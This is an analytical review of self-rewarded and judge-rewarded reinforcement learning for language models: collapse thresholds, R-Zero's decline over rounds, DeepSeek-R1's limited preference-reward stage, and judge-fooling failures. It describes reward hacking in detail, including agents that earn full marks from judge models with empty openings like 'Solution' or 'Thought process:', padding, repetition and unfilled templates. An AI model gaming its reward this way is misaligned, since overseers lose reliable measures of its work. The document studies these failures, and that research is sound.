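Rewarding variety is an obvious way to keep one answer from taking over. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculated how strong that reward must be. They define exploration as any part of the training that keeps probability spread over several answers, and collapse as one answer taking over a question, even if accuracy hasn't fallen.

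In their simplest case, a question has $n$ possible answers and the reward is the chance that another attempt agrees. A term of strength $c$ pulls the agent toward giving every answer the same probability. If the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally, the two forces balance when

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

With ten possible answers, one answer takes over whenever $c$ is below 0.1, and the answers always spread out when $c$ is above 0.278. Between those values, the outcome depends on the starting point. At $c = 0.2$, the forces balance at $M$ = 0.24 and $M$ = 0.76, so a leading answer that starts at 20% loses its advantage, but one that starts at 30% grows to about 76%. The exploration needed to keep answers spread out is therefore weakest early in training, before any answer is far ahead.

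For the majority-vote reward with ten answers and 16 attempts, the two limits are higher, at 0.363 and 0.766. These limits help explain the sweep, where the drift penalty of 0.005 was far too weak by comparison. The comparison is rough because that penalty pulls toward the original model rather than toward equal probabilities. In the same theory, temperature changes how fast an answer takes over but not whether it does.

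Hwang and Hwang then tested a bonus for rare answers. Their formula gives a minimum strength of $1/\ln(G-1)$ for $G$ attempts per question, or 0.514 for eight attempts, if the bonus is added before GRPO divides the rewards by their spread. A bonus added afterwards needs to be about 2.7 times as strong.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 mathematics problems, using true answers to select problems so that half the starting majorities were wrong. The main runs used a bonus of 0.6, just above the predicted minimum, and a scan of other values over three seeds put the real threshold between 0.45 and 0.6. At step 200, one answer had taken over the following shares of the problems they tracked:

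| Training | Seeds | Problems taken over by one answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6 | 66–79% |
| Bonus of 0.6, added before the division | 6 | 0–2% |
| Bonus of 0.6, added after the division | 5 | 62–77% |

A formula that predicts a workable setting before training would be useful to an unattended system, which can't rely on a person's trial and error. But preserving variety eliminated most of the improvement in accuracy. Without the bonus, single-attempt accuracy rose from 35.4% to 48.1%. With the bonus added before the division, it reached only 36.5%.

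The model trained with the bonus got at least one of 32 attempts right on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% for the model trained without it. But a correct attempt is useful only if something can pick it out. When a separate grading model chose among 32 attempts, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The same procedure scored 60.3% on the untrained model, so training lowered accuracy both with and without the bonus.

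Hwang and Hwang also prove that exploration that treats all answers alike cannot correct a wrong majority, because it never changes how the answers rank. Like the sharpening theorem, this proof covers one question at a time. Accuracy in the run without a bonus was still well above its starting level at step 200, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bonus would prevent a later fall.

### A slower judge

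*Co-rewarding* changes where the votes come from. In the first version, another model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the answer key for the other. In the second version, the key is the majority answer of a teacher model, whose parameters are a slowly updated average of the agent's past parameters. If the agent starts giving every question the same answer, it loses reward as long as the teacher's majority answers differ from it.

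On the MATH problems, both versions stayed stable for about 150 steps, while the ordinary self-generated rewards collapsed. On a 14,000-problem version of DAPO, the rewording version collapsed too, but the teacher version lasted the full run of about 300 steps. The team monitored the runs on 5,000 test questions with true answers. The experiments section lists the settings but doesn't explain how the team chose them.

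The benchmark scores barely reflect these collapses. After training on DAPO, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 80.6% on 500 mathematics problems with the teacher version and 78.6% with the ordinary majority vote. A collapsed agent could hardly score that high, so the second figure probably comes from a checkpoint before the collapse.

Updating the teacher seems to help. With a frozen teacher, the same model scored 78.0% on those problems, and 88.4% instead of 94.0% on a grade-school mathematics test. But if the agent collapses, an updated teacher could eventually collapse too. The teacher retains 99% of its old parameters at each step early in training and 99.99% by the end. At the final rate, it would take about 7,000 steps to move halfway toward the agent, so a 300-step run can't show whether the teacher would eventually collapse.

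The teacher version clearly outlasted the majority vote under the same settings, but it's less clear that it would outlast a well-tuned majority vote. The teacher version's run covered about 38,000 questions, counting repeats, while the most stable majority-vote run in the sweep covered about 64,000 before it collapsed. *Co-rewarding* used a learning rate three times as high, which probably changed its agent more with each step, so the comparison is slightly unfair to it.

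## R-Zero: gains at the best round and losses by the tenth

Self-Rewarded Training doesn't need an answer key, but it still needs questions that people wrote. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), one copy of a language model invents mathematics problems and another copy learns to solve them, so people don't have to write the questions either. The supply of new problems never runs out, and in the earlier experiments majority-vote training collapsed when it had a large supply of them.

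Later teams have used R-Zero as a baseline and run it for longer than in the original paper. One team tested it on the small open model Qwen3-4B-Base and found that the model trained with R-Zero scored about three points higher than the untrained model in its best round, but more than eleven points lower by the tenth.

### A questioner and a solver

Both models start as copies of the same base model. The questioner, which the paper calls the Challenger, writes problems, and the solver answers them. The solver is the agent whose scores people report, and its own majority vote is the judge. One round goes as follows:

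1. The questioner writes problems, and the solver answers each one ten times without learning from them yet. The questioner trains on a reward that is highest when about half of the solver's answers agree.
2. The trained questioner writes 8,000 new problems. The solver answers each one ten times, and the program keeps the problems on which three to seven answers match the most common one.
3. The solver trains on the remaining problems, using its own most common answers as the answer key.

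If $\hat{p}$ is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, the questioner's reward is

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

The questioner's reward for a problem is 1 when five of the ten answers agree, 0.6 when seven agree, and 0 when all ten agree. To discourage the questioner from repeating problems, the program also groups problems with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward.

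Huang and colleagues justify the target of one half with a result from earlier research. If the solver earns its reward with probability $p$, its distance from the best possible solver is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which is largest at $p = 1/2$. But the solver earns its reward here by matching the vote, so the result describes how much it can still learn about agreeing with itself. Learning to do that may or may not improve its mathematics.

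The solver's answers can vary because a problem is hard or because it is flawed, and the reward doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose the questioner generates a problem that requires the area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. The problem has no single answer, and in ten attempts the solver gives 25 (the area of a square) five times, 24 three times and 21 twice. The questioner earns the full reward, the problem passes the filter, and the solver is then trained on 25 as the correct answer. If the problem had also specified that one side is 3, all ten answers would have been 21. The questioner would then have earned nothing for a sound problem, and the filter would have removed it.

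### Three rounds in the headline and a fall in the fourth

Each round trains the solver for 15 steps, and the main results come from step 45, the end of the third round. By then Qwen3-4B-Base had gained 6.49 points on average over seven mathematics benchmarks, according to the abstract. The team used the same stopping point for every model, so they didn't pick a flattering round for each one. But the third round is also where this model peaked, as the results for a fourth round show:

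| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths average, separate questioner and solver | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.12 | 46.52 |
| Correct majority answers | 71.0% | 56.2% | 48.8% | 42.2% |
| Maths average, one model in both roles | 47.31 | 46.95 | 45.57 | 43.89 |
| Correct majority answers | 63.4% | 46.6% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

The base model scored 42.57, so even after the fourth round the solver was ahead of where it started.

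Huang and colleagues reported the decline in all three model sizes they tested, and in one version of the paper they discuss it under the heading "The Inevitability of Collapse". The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The abstract mentions none of this. It describes a "fully autonomous" framework and a self-improving curriculum, and gives the gain at three rounds.

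The team first suspected errors in the answer key, since the share of majority answers that were correct fell in every round. However, the smallest model began to decline when 70.6% of its majority answers were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until the share fell to 48.8%. They concluded that wrong answers were not the only cause, and suggested that a model trained entirely on its own output may lose variety or amplify its own biases. The comparison isn't decisive, because a small model may tolerate fewer errors than a larger one. The percentages also don't separate majority answers that were wrong because the solver made a mistake from those that were wrong because the problem had no right answer.

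### What the choice of round leaves out

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on the same model and compared it with R-Quest, their own modified version. These are the averages over the same seven benchmarks:

| | Base model | Best of the first five rounds | Round 10 | Round 10 minus base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | 46.17 | 49.10 | 34.60 | −11.57 |
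| R-Quest | 46.17 | 51.64 | 51.92 | +5.75 |

R-Zero again peaked in round 3 and then fell well below the untrained model. Ten rounds contain only 150 solver steps.

Li's team measured a higher score for the base model than the original paper did, but almost the same peak for R-Zero, so R-Zero's best gain falls from about 6.5 points to 2.9. More than half of the difference between the two base scores comes from one benchmark, Minerva, where the original team measured 38.24 and Li's team 51.84. The teams used different language models to check answers, which may explain part of the difference.

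For each method, the main results table in *Questioning the Questions* includes only the best of the first five rounds. Li and colleagues chose the round with the highest average on the benchmarks they were reporting. Eureka's reporting rule was similar. The table shows that R-Zero beats its base model by 2.93 points, but not the later loss, which appears in the ten-round graph.

They also chose the round separately for mathematics, coding and general reasoning, so a method's three scores may come from three different checkpoints.

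Choosing a round by its score on the reported benchmarks also inflates that score, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to have benefited from luck. If five rounds were equally good and each score had an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest would exceed the true value by about $1.16\sigma$ on average. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, trained each of their models five times and found standard deviations of at most 0.4 points on a similar average. With that much noise, luck would add about half a point, far less than the 14.5 points between R-Zero's best round and its tenth.

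Wang and colleagues also measured the effect of choosing a round more directly. They ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each and scored the checkpoints in several ways:

| Checkpoint reported | Average over six methods | The run labelled R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Last round | 39.01 | 44.32 |
| Chosen on separate validation questions | 47.01 | 48.62 |
| Best on the test questions | 47.15 | 48.74 |

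Choosing a round instead of using the last one added 8 points, while choosing it on the test questions instead of on separate ones added only 0.14 points on average. Selecting on test questions is still a flaw, but for a claim about unattended training, the larger problem is choosing a round at all.

### Fifteen rounds in another laboratory

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* shares no authors with *R-Zero*, so its runs are a useful independent check, but they are easy to misread. An early section says R-Zero, trained for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, peaked in round 4 and then declined. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues call the run with that peak "Vanilla" and describe it as a bare loop they built themselves, which graded answers against the correct ones. That run fell from 42.99 to 28.93. The run they label R-Zero in the full comparison peaked at 48.74 in round 9 and ended at 44.32.

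Another laboratory therefore also found the decline, but its timing and size vary a lot. R-Zero lost 14.5 points from its peak over ten rounds in the experiment by Li's team, but 4.4 points over 15 rounds in this one. The scores here measure accuracy on one collection of problems, not the average over seven benchmarks, so their levels can't be compared with those in the earlier tables. All six methods in this experiment ended 4.4 to 14.1 points below their peaks.

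A wrong vote can't explain the bare loop's decline. Between rounds 4 and 15, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell by almost half. This fits the suggestion by Huang's team that lost variety contributes to the decline. The result is still surprising, since agents trained on true answers kept improving in the Self-Rewarded Training experiments. The learning rate may be the cause, since the one listed in the paper is ten times the rate that Li and colleagues used.

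Both teams had an interest in seeing the baseline fail. Li's team was introducing R-Quest and Wang's team a rule for stopping such loops, and both look more useful the worse R-Zero does. A team also tends to spend more effort tuning its own method than the baseline. Neither team reports looking for settings that would keep R-Zero stable for ten rounds, though the sweeps described earlier suggest that better settings could delay the decline.

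There are still good reasons to believe the basic finding. R-Zero was the first to report a decline, although this did not help the case for its own method. R-Quest used the released R-Zero code, and two R-Zero researchers, including the first author, worked on it. Its main table reported R-Zero's best round, which made the baseline look better than its round 10 result would have.

### Problems that have no answer

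To check whether the problems were the cause, Li and colleagues sampled 200 from each of R-Zero's first five rounds and asked GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, whether each was valid. A valid problem had to be complete, free of contradictions and possible to mark. The share of valid problems fell from 76.5% in round 1 to 39.5% in round 5.

The agreement filter lowered the share of valid problems. Only 27.64% of the problems that passed it in round 5 were valid. If the percentages before and after filtering describe the same pool, a valid problem was about 0.6 times as likely to pass as an invalid one.

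The filter removes some bad problems by discarding those with very low agreement, but it also discards those on which the solver nearly always agrees with itself, and these are likely to be sound. Huang's team had expected the filter to improve quality, because very low agreement is often a sign of an ambiguous problem. The filter was still useful over three rounds, since the maths average fell from 49.07 to 47.35 when the team turned it off. Easy problems teach the solver little, so a filter can help at first even while it raises the share of bad problems.

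#### A repair experiment

A growing share of invalid problems could be a side effect of the decline, so Li's team tested whether training on such problems does harm. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each of two sets of 1,273 problems, which shared the same 766 valid problems. One set also contained 507 invalid problems. The other contained versions of those 507 that GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired, keeping the topic and changing the difficulty as little as possible.

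The two models did about equally well at first and then diverged. The model trained on repaired problems finished at 49.91, and the one trained on the originals finished at 46.54, barely above the base model's 46.17. In this test, having 40% invalid problems removed nearly all of the gain from training.

The experiment shows that repairing invalid problems helps, but it doesn't quite show that invalid problems do damage. The repaired set also contains 507 more valid problems, which a stronger model shaped. Training on only the 766 originally valid problems would have separated the effect of removing invalid problems from the effect of adding repaired ones. Training on the original set also didn't push the model below its starting point, so that result alone doesn't explain a loss of 11.57 points. The higher share of invalid problems in later rounds might explain it, or the damage might build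 up from round to round.

Wrong training answers appear to be a further cause of the decline. In R-Zero's tenth round, 49.0% of new problems were valid, a higher share than in the fifth, but the solver had become much worse. The majority answer was correct on only 2.06% of those valid problems, so by then the solver was training almost entirely on wrong answers, even when the problems made sense.

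#### The same problem in different words

The problems also became repetitive. By round 5, the five most common types made up 69.0% of a sample of the solver's training problems, up from 17.0% in round 1.

R-Zero's repetition penalty missed this because it compares wording. In one sample, it split the most common type of problem into 22 groups. Suppose one type makes up 30% of a batch. If the penalty treated those problems as one group, each would lose 0.30 of its reward. If it split them evenly into 22 groups, each would lose less than 0.014. The questioner can therefore keep earning a high reward from the same problem by changing the names and numbers.

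### Loops that lasted longer

R-Quest is the strongest evidence that this type of loop can last. In all ten rounds it scored higher than R-Zero's best, and its own best score came in round 10.

R-Quest adds two checks to R-Zero. First, the solver reads each new problem nine times and may reply that it is invalid. If more than half of the replies say so, the questioner gets a negative reward. Then a frozen copy of the base model compares the problem with eight others from the batch, and the questioner earns nothing if any of them is the same type. If a share $p$ of the batch is of that type, the problem's chance of passing is about

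$$(1-p)^8$$

This is 43% when the type makes up a tenth of the batch and 6% when it makes up three tenths.

The checks seem to work for the reasons Li's team gives. From round 4 onward, at least 94.5% of R-Quest's problems were valid. Without the validity check, the loop collapsed in the later rounds. Without the check for repetition, performance declined more gently and stayed above the base model's.

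R-Quest's score at round 10 was only 0.28 points above the best of its first five rounds. A difference that small could be noise, so it's safer to say that R-Quest levelled off at a high score than that it was still improving. The ten-round result also comes from a single base model.

Most importantly, the solver's ability to spot bad problems came from outside the loop. Li and colleagues collected problems from five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge which were valid and solve those that were. People reviewed the cases that remained doubtful. The solver trained on 1,943 of these problems before its first round, and they made up 10% of its training data in every later round. The loop made no further calls to a stronger model, but the solver kept training on that model's answers. An unattended system would also need someone to supply such a collection, because it would have no earlier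 failed run to build one from.

Even with this help, the solver often misjudged whether a problem was valid. After round 10, it rejected 86% of invalid held-out problems, but the reported accuracy implies that it also rejected about 40% of valid ones.

#### Pictures and search engines

Other teams have adapted the questioner and solver to new tasks. *MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trains models to reason about images. One copy of the model describes a picture and writes questions about it, a second writes code that draws the picture, and a third answers the questions and learns from the majority vote among its own answers.

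Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. Zero*, trained agents that answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. Their questioner writes an answer along with each question, and its instructions require support from the passages it has read. The solver is rewarded for matching that answer, not its own vote. If $k$ of $n$ attempts match, the questioner's reward, apart from a bonus for correct formatting, is

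$$\frac{n-k}{n-1} \quad \text{for } 0 < k < n, \qquad 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

When the solver attempts a question five times, the reward is 1 if one attempt is correct and 0.25 if four are. There is no reward if every attempt is wrong, which discourages impossible questions and wrong answers.

These are the average scores after each round, in percent:

| Run | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
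|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-Zero*, 8-billion-parameter model (base 50.7) | 53.0 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.5 |
| *MM-Zero*, 4-billion-parameter model (base 50.2) | 53.5 | 52.8 | 53.4 | | |
| *MM-Zero*, 8-billion-parameter model without the reward for varied pictures (base 50.3) | 51.7 | 51.3 | 49.4 | | |
| *Dr. Zero*, 3-billion-parameter model | 30.4 | 31.9 | 32.6 | | |
| *Dr. Zero*, 7-billion-parameter model | 36.6 | 37.2 | 36.0 | | |

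The larger *MM-Zero* model improved in all five rounds, which is evidence that such loops don't always get worse after three or four. However, most of the gain came in the first round, and the last two rounds added only 0.4 points. (The paper's text reports 56.6 for round 5, but the benchmark scores in the table average 54.5.) The smaller model was no better after three rounds than after one.

The loop's stability also depended on human-designed rewards. When the team removed the reward for varied pictures, the questioner turned to types that were easy to draw, such as histograms, and by the third round the solver was worse than the base model. When they removed a limit on the reward for answerable pictures, the model increasingly wrote the answers into the pictures. The researchers explained both failures by looking through samples of the pictures.

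Dr. Zero levelled off instead of collapsing. Its larger model ended slightly below its first-round score, and Yue and colleagues report that further rounds brought little or no improvement for either size. Drawing answers from real documents may have prevented a decline like R-Zero's, although three rounds are too few to be sure. The paper's main table reports each model's best round on the benchmarks it includes, which is round 3 for the smaller model and round 2 for the larger one. This leaves out the larger model's final drop from 37.2 to 36.0.

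Some newer loops add guidance or another trained part. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduced R-Few, which uses some human data, so any stability it achieves is evidence about a loop with some supervision. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the questioner and solver so that the loop can also cover tasks whose answers nobody can check mechanically. That judge could become steadily more generous, as the one in Meta-Rewarding did. J-Zero uses pairs of answers whose order of preference is set in advance, which could prevent this drift for as long as the preset order remains a good guide to quality.

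## Watching a run and changing it: DeepSeek-R1 and two collapsed runs

The teams that ran R-Zero and its successors mostly let each loop finish and then chose a round. In other projects, people watch a run in progress and change the reward, the judge or the length of a stage when something looks wrong. They then publish the model from the changed version. Three cases from 2025 are documented well enough to show what people noticed and what they did about it.

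### DeepSeek-R1: preference rewards for the last 400 steps

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and published a fuller account in *Nature* that September. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of reward used in training. For mathematics, code and logic, a program checked each answer against a key or ran the model's code on test cases. For general requests such as writing, a learned preference model scored the answers.

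That preference model was the judge, and it was trained on the preferences of another language model, DeepSeek-V3. The team showed V3, one of their earlier models, pairs of answers, asked it four times which was better, and kept 66,000 pairs on which its average verdict was clear. R1 also started from V3's base model, so the agent shared a base model with the source of the judge's training labels.

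The final stage of R1's training lasted 1,700 steps. The team added the general requests and the preference rewards only for the last 400, because they found that more steps with this reward "may lead to reward hacking". They trained a related model, R1-Zero, on checkable rewards alone for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Programs still checked the reasoning problems in R1's last 400 steps, so the 400-step limit applies to a mixed reward. A run on preference rewards alone might lead to reward hacking sooner.

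A graph in the supplement, which is included in the longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows the reward rising during training while the agent's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. To see this, the team needed programming problems with test cases as ground truth.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports the same pattern in a more recent experiment, where the reward from a language-model judge rose as accuracy fell. The gap between training reward and reward on held-out questions was much smaller when the reward came from the judge than when it came from true answers, so the usual check for overfitting would have looked reassuring.

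In the text beside the graph, DeepSeek doesn't say which run it shows, how many runs behaved this way, or how the team chose 400 steps. Codeforces also tests a different skill from the one the preference model was scoring. The agent may have fooled the preference model, as the team believes, or it may have become better at chatting and worse at programming, similar to the trade-off between skills that the Olmo team found. Either would be a problem for an unattended run, but only the first is reward hacking.

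The published record looks much smoother. These are scores from successive stages:

| | After the first worked examples | After the first reinforcement-learning stage | After more worked examples | Released R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |

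The table shows that the last stage as a whole made the model far better at chat and better at programming. But the last two columns are 1,700 steps apart, and the model trained without preference rewards for the first 1,300. Its Codeforces rating could have risen during those steps and fallen during the last 400, and the table would look the same. A score from step 1,300 would show whether this happened.

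The chat gains also need caution. The team collected its preference pairs with Arena-Hard's prompt format, so some of the 17-point gain on that benchmark may come from learning what judges given that prompt prefer.

The DeepSeek-R1 report lists three people who oversaw the final phase and monitored the training. The team could tell that some changes were needed by reading the outputs, without an answer key. R1's reasoning mixed languages, so they added a reward for keeping to one. In the last stage, sampling at the earlier temperature of 1.0 produced incoherent text, so they lowered it to 0.7.

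### PURE: a collapse within five steps

DeepSeek had also tried and abandoned a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's report, lists the reasons: steps were hard to define, it was hard to tell whether an intermediate step was right, and the agent would inevitably hack the reward.

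Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, thought part of the trouble lay in how training adds up the scores. In the usual method, a step gets credit for its own score plus the scores of all later steps. Their method, called PURE, uses the lowest of those scores instead:

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} r_i \qquad\qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \min(r_t, \dots, r_n)$$

Here $r_i$ is the judge's score for step $i$ of an $n$-step solution. (I have left out the discount on later scores; under PURE, steps after the worst one get no credit.)

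If the judge scores three steps at 0.5, 0.5 and −0.8, the sum is 0.2 and the minimum is −0.8. If the agent starts with four extra remarks worth 0.5 each, the sum rises to 2.2 but the minimum doesn't change. When the sum was the reward, the agent learned to plan at length and never solve the problem. Those runs collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average benchmark score had dropped to about 30, below the untrained model's 39.5.

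Taking the minimum only delayed the hacking, which still appeared in every experiment when the agent trained on step scores alone. In the run that the team plotted, it appeared at step 270. The agent's answers shrank to "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The judge reads from left to right, so it gave a harmless opening a high score even when no solution followed. The team saw the reward rise as accuracy against the answer key fell, though reading the outputs would also have revealed the problem. Supplying true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and produced the team's best model.

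The collapse they examined most closely happened in a run that already had this remedy. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, and the team had doubled the weight of the step scores. Events went as follows:

- Until step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than correct ones, and training went well.
- At step 361, some answers that the checker had marked correct were highly repetitive or ran into the length limit, for the first time in the run.
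- At step 365, rewards and accuracy dropped sharply.
- Until about step 380, answers of both kinds kept getting longer and more repetitive.

Each step contained one parameter change, so the collapse took five changes. Cheng and colleagues blame it on repetitive answers that counted as correct. The checker compares only the final answer with the key, so an agent that rambled but reached the right answer got full marks. The step-scoring judge didn't mark the rambling down either, because its training data contained none. Using true answers in the reward therefore didn't prevent this failure. The explanation rests mainly on the order of events in one run, though that order is clear.

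The first warning, repetition among correct answers, was easy to miss. Wrong answers were already repetitive, so repetition across all answers would have been a less clear signal, and separating correct answers from wrong ones requires an answer key. A program with a key could have flagged the warning at step 361, but a person checking the charts every hour would probably have found the agent already ruined.

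The team then tried giving the repetitive answers a reward of zero, which didn't help much. Their repetition measure detects identical stretches of text, and the agent learned to repeat itself in slightly different words. The measure would catch "Now add 3. Now add 3." but not "Now add 3. Next, include another 3." Cheng and colleagues offer no working fix for this collapse, but they recommend better judges.

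Patches have led to new exploits in other projects too. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), agents fooled a small judge model with long replies, needless questions and repeated lines. Better filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the agent split simple operations into many tiny steps when the reward included the share of correct steps, and put the whole solution into one step when the reward was divided by the number of steps.

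PURE's benchmark table shows little of this because it gives the score of the best checkpoint saved during training. The team saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, so a run that collapsed at step 365 would still have an intact one from step 350. PURE says hacking is inevitable when training on step scores alone. But for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the table lists an average of 49.3 for that method and 48.3 for training on true answers, so someone who read only the table might conclude that the judge can replace the answer key.

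### One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge: an agent that stopped answering

In the third case, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a model on questions with known answers. Because a correct answer can take many forms, a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each response matched the reference answer. When the run collapsed, the trained model's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from its starting point rose sharply.

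Detecting either of those signs doesn't require ground truth. When the researchers looked at the responses, they found openings with nothing after them, such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked these as correct even though it was given the right answer.

An agent would end up there because writing two words can earn more reward than solving problems. On a test set of grade-school mathematics problems, this judge accepted the words "Thought process:" 90.9% of the time. If an agent can solve 70% of the problems and the judge grades real solutions perfectly, the agent earns an average of 0.70 for solving them and 0.91 for writing those two words.

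To repair the judge, the team took 20,000 questions, had GPT-4o-mini write solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 graded answers from earlier research. Then they trained new judges on the combined set. They tested each judge on ten empty responses, including a blank space, a colon and the word "Solution", across five sets of questions. The table gives the percentage that each judge wrongly accepted:

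| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, used in the collapsed run | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| The 7B model trained on the 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| The 7B model trained on those and the 20,000 fragments | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The repaired judge also agreed with human graders about as well as before, so it hadn't just learned to reject more. Most of the improvement over the plain 7B model came from the older graded answers, and the fragments removed most of what was left. None of the ten test responses appeared among the fragments, which makes the result more convincing.

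Still, the main experiments test the repaired judge on a fixed list and don't train a new agent against it. Training keeps pushing an agent toward whatever the judge accepts, as happened with the synonyms in PURE. Zhao and colleagues suggest studying phrases from the end of a solution, such as those that signal a final check.

They also found a much simpler fix for mathematics. When they removed the question from the 72B judge's prompt and left only the response and the reference answer, its error rate on the grade-school problems fell from 87.6% to zero. On a set of general reasoning questions, it fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and many of those answers can't be judged without the question.

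A failure described in *Debate as Reward* (2026) may help explain why this works. An agent that was supposed to propose research ideas returned an unfilled template with a placeholder for the answer. The judge had the abstract of the real paper for comparison, so it supplied the missing idea itself and gave full marks. A judge that sees a mathematics question and an empty response might similarly fill in the solution, though Zhao's results don't establish this.

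The average reward in that experiment stayed near zero for six epochs, then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by epoch 11. In a figure, that curve would have looked like an agent learning its task. The team read samples that had received full marks, discovered that the agent had not learned the task, and then modified the judge.

Zhao's team plotted the collapsed run next to one that hadn't collapsed. A reader who saw only the second curve would have had no reason to suspect that a judge might accept a colon as a solution. Readers learned of the failure because the team made it the subject of the paper.

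### The case that this is ordinary engineering

A researcher might reply that watching a complicated system, finding faults and fixing them is ordinary engineering. Nobody at DeepSeek claimed that R1 had trained itself unattended, and the teams disclosed what they did. In its report, DeepSeek had already warned about reward hacking and described the process reward model it abandoned, and the *Nature* paper gives the exact number of steps. Cheng and colleagues devote a section to the collapse in their training.

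*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a technical report from the chip maker NVIDIA, suggests that such limits are still in use. It describes a model trained in stages, each with its own kind of task. In the stage for long documents, a language-model judge graded the answers. The team ran this stage for only about 30 steps because the number of tokens generated by the model being trained grew rapidly after that. They didn't need ground truth to notice this, since a program can count tokens. The report doesn't say whether the longer answers were worse, so the team may have stopped to save computing power as much as to protect quality.

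The stage that used a preference judge also took around 30 steps. This isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek's 400, because NVIDIA's steps were larger. NVIDIA used 128 prompts per step, or about 3,800 in all. DeepSeek would have used 12,800 prompts if it kept the batch size from its earlier stage.

Preference training could also keep working past 30 steps. In a separate comparison, the NVIDIA team ran it for 160 steps, with results scored by the benchmark's own language-model judge. The score on difficult prompts rose from 71.5 to 81.7 at step 100, then leveled off and was 80.7 at step 160. The creative writing score kept rising, from 40.6 to 68.6 at step 100 and 71.2 at step 160.

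The same report discloses that training on one kind of task sometimes hurt performance on another. To fix this, the team added a stage in which the agent learned from earlier checkpoints that were strong in particular areas. For mathematics, the teacher was the checkpoint from before any reinforcement learning.

I find the reply convincing as a defence of the researchers.

But disclosure doesn't cover failures that nobody writes up, and disclosing a limit, like any other early stop, doesn't show what would have happened past it. NVIDIA's readers don't learn how the agent would have scored after 300 steps, and DeepSeek's paper gives its readers only one graph.

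A better reward model may also make some interventions unnecessary. The first report in NVIDIA's series, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), describes preference training that collapsed early with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The team extended stable training from 350 steps to 950 by adding a drift penalty, changing how training averages over long answers, and reshaping the rewards. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these changes, and the results were as good or slightly better.

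Size alone probably doesn't explain this, since the judge that accepted "Solution" also had 72 billion parameters and did far worse than its 7-billion-parameter relative. NVIDIA's judge had been trained on preferences, while Zhao's was a general chatbot with a grading prompt. Someone setting up an unattended run would need to know in advance which kind of judge they had, but both teams found out by watching a run collapse.

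## Failed runs that are not published

We know about the collapses in PURE and the one-token study because the teams chose to write about them. Nobody appears to have counted the agent-judge runs that researchers abandoned and never described, so the share of runs that fail is unknown.

The closest thing to a count of one project's unpublished runs is the amount of computing it used. Most of the computing for Self-Rewarded Training went into work outside the final results, but that work could have been a few long failures or hundreds of short tests.

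A count of failed runs would also need a rule for what to include. A run can end because the method failed, because the code had a bug, or because someone else needed the machines. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, sorts failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with a negative result, and cases where nobody can tell which. Many abandoned training runs probably belong in the last group, since a team that suspects a bug tends to fix something and start again. Lee wants more failures published, but not every unsuccessful attempt. One of Lee's examples is a preliminary computation that didn't converge, which may reflect only an implementation choice. Such runs matter a lot for claims about unattended training, though, because nobody would be there to fix the implementation.

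### What published self-improvement studies report

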